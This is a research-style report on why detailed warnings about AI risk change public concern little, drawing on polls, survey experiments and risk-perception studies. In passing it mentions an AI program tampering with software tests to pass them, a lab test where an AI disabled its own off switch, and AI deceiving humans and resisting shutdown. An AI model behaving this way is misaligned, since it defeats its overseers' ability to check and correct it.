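# Why detailed risk information often fails to move public concern about AI

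## What public concern about AI is and how it is measured

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people outside the field express about what the technology may do to them, their society or humanity as a whole. Researchers and campaigners have tried for years to increase this concern, mostly by explaining in detail how things could go wrong. Their explanations often change opinion less than they expect. In an early case, from the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity" and called for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. The polling company YouGov asked one group of Americans whether they would support a pause, without mentioning the letter, and 57% said yes. Among another group, who first read about the letter and its signatories' fears, 61% said yes.

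Warnings of this kind rely on the terms misalignment, catastrophic risk and existential risk. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In a mild case, a program rewarded for passing software tests learns to tamper with the tests. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, whether a person misuses AI, for example to shut down a power grid, or an AI system causes the harm on its own. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Misalignment is a cause of harm, while the other two terms describe the scale of the harm. A misaligned system may do only trivial damage, and a system that does exactly what a malicious user asks may cause a catastrophe.

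### Five meanings of concern

"Concern" can mean five different things. The first is a judgment of likelihood, such as thinking that AI will probably do a certain harm. The second is worry, which a person may not feel even about a harm they think is likely. In the rest of this report, "concern" means worry. The third is support for a policy, such as a law on safety testing. The fourth is priority, which pollsters also call salience, and it means where a person ranks AI among all the problems they want dealt with. The fifth is action, such as voting on the issue, giving money or writing to a representative.

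People's concern about a risk does not always match how likely they think it is. In the same 2023 poll, YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine things that might end the human race, with separate questions on likelihood and concern. While 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to do so, only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. Slightly more respondents were concerned about AI than about an act of God, though fewer thought it likely to end the human race, perhaps because some believers do not fear an act of God.

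People also judge the country's prospects separately from their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

People can support regulating AI without being worried about it. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 59% wanted strict regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports survey results from early 2026. Among people who expected AI's effect on the United States to be very positive, 43% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it, though this figure is rough because the group numbered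 only about 90. People can also believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

A message can therefore succeed on one measure and fail on another. A report might convince readers that a disaster is possible without worrying them, or worry them without changing how they vote. Still, the five measures fall into a loose order. Most people need some belief or feeling about a danger before they support a law against it, and few give time to an issue they consider a low priority. Warnings lose some of their effect between information and belief or worry, where imagination, party loyalty and trust in the messenger all matter. They lose more between belief and policy support, priority and action.

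### Who answers the questions

How well a poll's figures describe the public depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster contacts people at random, so nearly everyone in the population could be included. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. Other organisations recruit members of online panels at random, mostly by post. Verian (2026), a British research firm, draws its panel from a controlled sample of addresses in the Royal Mail's database. This costs more than letting any adult join, but Verian says it usually gives better data.

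Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can mislead badly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov's panel is also opt-in. The company picks respondents who match a random sample of the population and weights their answers by age, education, past vote and other traits. This corrects for imbalances that YouGov can measure, but not for people who click through a survey carelessly.

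Results from even a good random sample vary by chance. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(D × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where D, the design effect, is the precision lost to weighting and similar adjustments. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers a second round of interviews in June and July, reports 1,320 respondents and a D of 1.67, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points either way for an answer near 50%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39% between the spring and summer rounds, and chance alone could produce a change of that size.

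### How concerned Americans were in 2026

Pollsters using different methods found a worried public in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults in which 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

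In September, interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll under the same name, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse was therefore the greater worry for most respondents, though many detailed warnings focus on misalignment. The question forced a choice, however, and many people fear both. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

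Roser, who writes for the website Our World in Data, compared five probability surveys to find out how much such figures depend on wording. One was an October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Four of the surveys compare as follows.

| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
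|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew, June) | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center (June–July) | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University (March) | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| ABC News (October) | Good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

In the fifth survey, by Gallup, 9% chose the positive answer. The positive share ranges from 9% to 42% across the surveys, and much of that range seems to depend on whether respondents could choose a middle answer. Comparing the Pew and ABC results suggests that most people in the middle would call AI good if pressed, but the questions differ too much to be sure. In all five surveys, though, negative answers outnumber positive ones. Strong views were also mostly negative in the ABC poll, where 17% called AI extremely bad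 for society and 2% called it extremely good.

Roser's title slightly overstates the case. Americans dislike AI in general and what they expect it to do to society, but some questions about specific uses draw a favourable majority or plurality. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), conducted in July, 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person and 35% agreed that it would make life worse, though 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Annenberg's respondents were hopeful about AI in medical research by 57% to 16%.

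Wording matters far more when the subject is extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI could potentially threaten humanity's survival. In March, YouGov found 41% concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, though the question did not mention AI. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI, and 27% of Jain's respondents thought it likely. The polls also differ in date and sample, but the figures fall as the wording requires respondents to commit to a stronger claim. "How concerned are you about the possibility" is also ambiguous, because respondents may be reporting how probable the event seems or how terrible it would be. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any probability above zero, but the figure should not be read as a forecast.

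The choice of answers also affects the results of milder questions. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) let people tick any number of feelings from a list, and 47% ticked "concerned" while 54% ticked "cautious". Some of the gap may come from YouGov's opt-in panel, but the gentler options on the list probably account for more of it.

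People outside the United States worry about AI too. In Britain, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025), in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, found that 39% of 3,727 adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, and pessimism about jobs and inequality.

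### How to tell whether a warning worked

Polls measure how concerned people are about AI. To test whether a particular warning raises concern, researchers run survey experiments. They randomly assign respondents to a group that reads the warning or a control group that reads either nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference in concern too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the warning. This comparison is valid even in an opt-in panel, where the level of concern may not match the public's, although the warning's effect may differ in the wider public.

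YouGov's 2023 question about a pause was an experiment of this sort. Another group read the letter's argument together with its critics' reply, and 60% of them supported a pause. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people in each group, a gap of less than roughly seven points could be due to chance, so the poll cannot show whether the letter had no effect or raised support by a few points. Many respondents had probably already seen the letter in the news, which makes the groups harder to compare.

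The control group matters because people's answers change between surveys. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer rounds, and the correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the spring answers predicted the summer ones perfectly. Many people changed their answers even though the average hardly moved. If a campaigner picked out the least worried people in spring, sent them a report and asked again in summer, some of them would be more worried, but that would also have happened without the report.

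Researchers and respondents can also distort the results. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the warning affects, still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data, so they cannot later pick out the one outcome that worked. It does not prevent the demand effect, in which respondents guess which answer the researchers want and give it. For example, someone who has just read two pages on AI disasters can easily guess that the researchers expect them to report more concern.

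Studies often report concern on a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned). If the control group averages 3.4 and people who read a warning average 3.6, one reader in five may have moved up one point while the others stayed where they were, or a few may have moved several points. Answers on such scales commonly have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about one point, so a difference of 0.2 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the warning would be the more worried of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. With 2,000 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is only about 0.06 points, so a study can reliably detect an effect that makes little practical difference.

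### The puzzle

Nearly three-quarters of Americans tell interviewers they are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, so most have already heard that it might be dangerous. This raises the questions of why detailed warnings add so little to that concern and why it so seldom becomes a priority. The limits of the survey scale explain a little of the first, because the 38% who are already "very concerned" cannot give a higher answer, though the other 62% can. Such limits explain almost none of the second, because 94% of voters leave AI out of their top two issues and so could still rank it higher.

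## The idea that people would worry if they knew more

People who write detailed warnings about AI usually assume that unconcerned people have not seen the evidence and would worry if they did. Researchers in science communication call this assumption the information-deficit model. Its first claim is that the public is unconcerned, or wrongly concerned, because it lacks facts, and its second is that supplying facts will correct this. The first claim could be true and the second false, for example if the people who know least never read the warnings.

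The model comes from research on the public understanding of science, which took shape in the 1980s. According to Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, scientists and governments feared that North Americans and Europeans were losing faith in science and that funding cuts would follow. Researchers in the United States and Britain wrote a quiz of textbook facts, with true-or-false items such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", and found that the public knew little. The results seemed to show that people opposed nuclear power or genetic engineering because they did not understand them.

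The model originally predicted that knowledge would reassure the public, whereas those who warn about AI expect knowledge to alarm the public. Both versions assume that informed people would come to agree with the experts, which fits AI poorly because its experts disagree with one another.

### The model as Bayesian updating

The strongest form of the model treats people as reasonable judges of evidence. Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how a rational person revises a belief. It works with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

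posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the person believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then reads about a laboratory test in which an AI system disabled its own off switch. She thinks a result like this is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, so her odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Her estimate has nearly tripled, but she still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

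A second piece of evidence with the same ratio would take her to 32% and a third to 59%, so a long report could in principle convince her. But the ratios multiply only if the pieces are independent. Ten arguments that share a premise may move her estimate little more than one would. Evidence she has already taken into account has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change her estimate. The same is true of an alarm from someone she expects to raise it whatever the facts.

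Most Americans have already heard that AI might be dangerous, so even a rational public might barely react to another report. Weak effects therefore do not refute the Bayesian version of the model, although they do count against the expectation that a report would change many minds. Bayes' rule also describes only how people update their beliefs, not how much they worry or how high a priority they give the issue.

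### How weakly knowledge and attitudes correlate

People who know more about science are only slightly more favourable towards it, which suggests that ignorance is not the main reason people distrust science. Allum and colleagues compared quiz scores with attitudes in 193 national surveys from 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found that a person one standard deviation above average in knowledge was only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science, on average across the surveys. Knowledge by itself accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

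The link between knowledge and attitudes varied far more by subject than by country. The coefficient between general knowledge and general attitudes to science was 0.14. It was close to zero for attitudes to genetically modified food and slightly negative for attitudes to environmental science. One of the environmental items asked whether modern science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", and a well-informed person might reject that without being hostile to science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better than general knowledge did, with a coefficient of about 0.07. That is still small, but the improvement is mildly encouraging for people who write about AI, because it suggests that relevant knowledge matters more than general education.

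Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), mostly the same team, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*. They used a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found a positive link in every country except Morocco. The coefficient was 0.158. Their measure of knowledge was crude (one of its three questions asked whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine), so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

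A simple correlation can also hide a link between knowledge and attitudes. Allum and colleagues cite Martin and Tait's 1992 finding that people with high levels of knowledge held both highly positive and highly negative attitudes to agricultural biotechnology. Knowledge went with firmer opinions on both sides, which would cancel out in a simple correlation. Sturgis and Allum had similarly concluded in 2004 that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in a more complex way than the deficit model implies.

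None of these surveys can show causation, since people who already like science may read more about it. Experiments that give people information are a better test of the remedy, but Sturgis and colleagues describe the experimental support for it as mixed at best.

### Why scientists keep returning to it

Sturgis and colleagues call the model the default assumption of many scientists and policymakers, and say it remains prominent after some forty years of criticism. One reason is that it is partly true. Surveys did find widespread ignorance of basic science, and a link between knowledge and attitudes turns up almost everywhere. The model probably also fits scientists' own experience. Many researchers came to fear misalignment by reading arguments, and they naturally expect the same arguments to persuade others. Acting on the model also means doing something they already know how to do, which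 is writing reports.

Critics have suggested that the idea that people would worry if they knew more also appeals to experts because it lets them blame disagreement on the public's ignorance, without asking whether an objection is justified. But a person who finds extinction scenarios too speculative may have understood them well.

### What political messages about AI changed

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers first tested what participants knew, and paid them for correct answers. Given three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% of the control group chose the correct one (prediction techniques), fewer than would be expected from guessing. Yet 66% expected AI to reduce the number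 of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Many people were pessimistic about AI without knowing much about it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public lacks concern because it lacks facts.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced statement combined the two. Afterwards, participants said whether politicians should intervene and why, and could sign one of three Change.org petitions. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the control group.

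| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement changed what people thought politicians should do and made them think of job losses, but it didn't make them more willing to sign a petition. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did.

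The effects on policy did not last either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. The groups were so small that they could have missed a lasting effect of less than about five points. Participants also had other things to think about, because Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen in the meantime.

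The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, which fits the Bayesian account because the bad news was new to them. But the experiment is an imperfect test of the deficit model. A politician's forecast, attached to a promise, is weak evidence about the future of work, and the researchers describe its effect as priming, which tends to fade faster than the effect of information. The statements also dealt with the economy and left out catastrophic risk.

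### Do people who know more about AI worry more?

Surveys that compare well-informed and poorly informed people seem to support the model better. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who work on or study AI and received 111 responses. He asked how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed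 that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also found more concern among people who knew more about AI. The 2,000 American adults polled took a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

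A correlation between knowledge and worry doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worry. Worry may come first, since people who fear AI have a reason to read about it. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their job, which many probably chose because they were worried. In a sample of 111, ten such people could produce a good part of a correlation of 0.23. Other traits, such as education, may also affect both knowledge and worry. In the public poll, 53% of high scorers had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers.

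The poll's quiz also partly measures the attitude it is supposed to explain. Respondents earned points for answering that AI can already deceive humans and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Both answers are correct, but someone who thinks AI is sinister could have guessed them. High scorers were also more enthusiastic about several benefits. For example, 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore be that high scorers were more willing to agree with strong statements of any kind.

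The result also depends on what counts as knowing about AI. Daily users supported unrestricted development at the same rate as low scorers (39%), and respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported it at a somewhat higher rate (46%).

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties, and Field ran a small experiment of this kind. Respondents read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that did not mention existential risk. Those who finished became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people finished, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The result neither supports nor undermines Field's suggestion that experts are sceptical largely because of unfamiliarity.

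### Eight weeks of argument

A short passage may give people too little information. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in March 2024, introduces a project that gave people far more. For that project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in spring 2023. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

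Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the project defined as human extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation. The median worried participant began at 25% and ended at 20%. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. A single person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to make the sceptics' change, and a ratio of more than 300 to move from 0.10% to 25%.

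Many of the small changes that did occur had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both sides understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. The sceptics therefore remained sceptical at the end even though they had no obvious lack of information about the case for worry.

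Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to assumptions the participants brought with them. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The groups began with different estimates of the risk and also disagreed about how strongly the same argument should change those estimates. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. One of the best test questions the group devised was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But even learning the answer to that would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

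The groups were closer than the headline figures suggest. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%, so they disagreed a good deal about timing. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Someone who wants action on AI may therefore not need to persuade sceptics that the probability is higher.

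The project involved only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed strongly. Most people have thought less about the question and may be easier to persuade. Still, the result counts against the idea that people resist warnings about AI mainly because they have not heard the arguments.

### When facts do persuade

The best evidence for the model comes from experiments with people who believe conspiracy theories, a group psychologists have often thought nearly immune to evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 American adults. They asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explain why, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation.

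In the first, average belief fell by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people and dropped the instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Halving the length of its replies made none either, which suggests that the amount of detail mattered little.

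The second experiment compared the dialogue with a conversation on an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue and by 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. Of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% leaned against it after the dialogue. Costello and colleagues note that in earlier research the effect was still present after two months, unlike the effect of the political statements about AI.

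These results show that facts and reasoned counterargument can change firmly held beliefs, and roughly by how much. A fall from 80.5% to 69.6% in one person's confidence would correspond to evidence only about 1.8 times as probable if the conspiracy theory is false as if it is true. The earlier example assumed stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3.

In these dialogues, the AI replied to the reasons each person had given, whereas someone writing a report about AI risk has to guess what readers doubt. A reader who thinks engineers could simply switch off a dangerous system may have to read thirty pages on other matters before reaching a reply, if there is one. Tailoring the replies probably helped a good deal, but the experiments do not show how much because every version of the conspiracy treatment was tailored.

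The dialogues also let people answer back, but a single tailored message with no further exchange kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. A campaigner who could answer each person's main objection in one message might therefore not need a conversation.

The most important difference may be that the AI could draw on claims that people can check. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave can look up the flag and learn that it had a horizontal rod along the top, but nobody can check whether a system that does not yet exist will pursue goals of its own. Warnings about AI include some checkable claims, such as laboratory test results, and these are close to what the sceptical forecasters said would change their minds. But forecasting extinction from those results still requires judgment, so a reader can accept every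 fact in a report and remain unpersuaded by the forecast.

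## How feeling and imagination shape judgments of risk

People judge danger partly by how it makes them feel, and a detailed report may not change that feeling. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, a paper on how people think about cancer, distinguishes risk as analysis, which relies on logic and deliberation, from risk as feelings, which are fast, instinctive reactions to danger. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is analysis, but someone with a few seconds to rate AI's risk for a pollster probably relies more on feeling.

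Psychologists call this kind of feeling affect. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a sense of "goodness" or "badness" that arises quickly, and that a person may not be conscious of. For example, the word "treasure" is enough to produce it.

### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Thinking of nuclear power, for example, calls up a feeling that comes from everything a person associates with it. The person then uses that feeling to judge both the risks and the benefits. If the feeling is bad, the risks seem high and the benefits low, and if it is good, the opposite happens.

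Risks and benefits are probably slightly positively correlated in the world, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, yet people tend to see riskier things as less beneficial. Smoking seems risky and of little benefit, for example, while vaccines seem safe and very beneficial. This pattern alone doesn't prove that feeling is responsible, since people might weigh the risks against the benefits and report the net result whether they are asked about risk or benefit. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether feeling shapes these judgments.

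In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and pesticides. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the others could take as long as they liked. If the link between perceived risk and benefit comes from feeling, it should be stronger when people hurry, because they have less time for analysis. For each item, the researchers correlated the two ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07.

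But the sample was small, and another analysis of the same data was less convincing. When the researchers correlated the ratings within each student, the correlations averaged −0.45 and −0.33, a borderline difference even on a test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction.

In the second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each text covered either risk or benefit, but not both. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefit also rose, from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text had not mentioned benefits.

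Many students did not react this way. The texts shifted the judgment they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other judgment shifted as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and shifted in the opposite direction 23% of the time. A text therefore produced both predicted changes in fewer than one case in four.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and found the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit overall. Contrary to one of the four predictions, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. The researchers point out that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feeling causes the relationship. A reader who learns that nuclear power is safe might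 instead reason that the country can build more of it, and conclude that it is more useful.

People who hear about AI's benefits may come to think it is safer, even if they hear no argument about safety. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may likewise discount its dangers.

### Does liking AI make it seem safer?

The best evidence on AI comes from a German survey reported in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). The 1,100 adults surveyed each rated 15 of 71 things AI might do within ten years. People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit (correlation −0.64). The table gives the average ratings of six of these developments on a scale from −100 to +100.

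| What AI might do | How likely | How risky | How useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 |
| Determine warfare | +24 | +66 | −23 |
| Make political decisions | −17 | +63 | −31 |
| Carry out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 |
| Serve as a conversation partner in elderly care | +34 | −6 | +26 |
| Create valuable works of art | +15 | −11 | −38 |

The conversation partner is the item most like a chatbot, and respondents considered it one of the three safest developments on the list. The works of art are an exception to the pattern, because people thought them safe but useless. Perceived risk accounts for only about 41% of the variation in perceived benefit, so many people see AI as both dangerous and useful.

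Experts seem to separate risk from usefulness better than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), the same team surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and found a correlation of only −0.30 between the two judgments. This would make sense if people who know more rely less on an overall feeling. But when the team compared the average ratings of the 71 developments instead of comparing people, the correlation was about −0.53 for the experts and −0.52 for the public, so the experts as a group also tended to rate riskier developments as less useful.

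Other surveys suggest that people have an overall attitude to AI. Gabbiadini (2024) found that people who saw more social risk in AI tended to see less social value in it. Clearer Thinking asked about 16 concerns, ranging from job losses to plagiarism, and found that people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the others, with a single factor dominating. A general good or bad feeling about AI would produce that result, but so would a general tendency to worry.

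*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier surveys in which people with more experience or knowledge of AI mostly viewed it more favourably. In a series of German studies, these people saw both lower risks and greater benefits, as the affect heuristic predicts. These findings don't show that using a chatbot makes people less afraid of AI, because people who distrust AI may avoid using it.

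It isn't clear that a more likeable chatbot seems safer. People tend to trust AI more when it resembles a human, and people who trust a system usually perceive less risk in it. Yet *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites earlier research in which a human-like system raised perceived risk. The study was therefore designed to test whether emotional trust affects perceived risk, without predicting the direction of the effect.

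### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some hazards feel much worse than others, and Paul Slovic and his colleagues tried to work out why. In a 1978 study that *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes, they asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as newness and whether people take the risk voluntarily. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of answers that rise and fall together. In this and later studies, two groups accounted for much of the difference between hazards. (A third factor, the number of people exposed, also appeared repeatedly.)

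The first group is dread. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, people dread a hazard that seems uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary, potentially catastrophic and dangerous to future generations. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is unknown or unobservable and its effects are delayed. Driving scores low on both because drivers feel in control and know what a crash is. A catastrophe in which humanity loses control of AI should score close to the maximum on both.

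In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) measured dread and unfamiliarity by asking 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Only generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, scored high on both. But when the workers rated overall risk, they put generative AI and internet browsing at the bottom, well below malware and identity theft.

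One reason may be that the researchers defined generative AI as a tool for creating content, which few workers would have associated with catastrophe. Another may be that unfamiliarity matters less than the theory suggests. In the Italian survey, perceived risk rose with dread for all seven hazards but was only weakly related to unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, and found one dominant dimension, mostly dread, that correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained barely more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth.

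The two-part scheme does not fit every hazard either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that for COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, involuntary exposure and lack of control sometimes formed a separate dimension. Dread is therefore the more reliable guide, and an AI catastrophe ought to inspire a great deal of dread.

### Why people do not fear an AI catastrophe more

People fear AI when asked about it, as Quinnipiac's September poll showed. But the interviewers had just raised the subject, as researchers do when they ask people to rate a list of hazards. Answers to such questions don't show how often people think of AI unprompted, which probably has more to do with the priority they give it.

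People can also dread something without expecting it. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people find terrifying but fairly improbable. Extinction caused by AI seems similar, since far fewer Americans call it likely than say it concerns them. An explanation needs to account for why it seems unlikely or remote to people, and why they so rarely think about it.

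In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper about how to mobilise the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three psychological barriers limit public concern about AI: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Other explanations are that people remember no example of an AI catastrophe, feel that one is distant and cannot grasp the number of potential victims. Most of the evidence for all these explanations comes from subjects other than AI.

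### No example to remember

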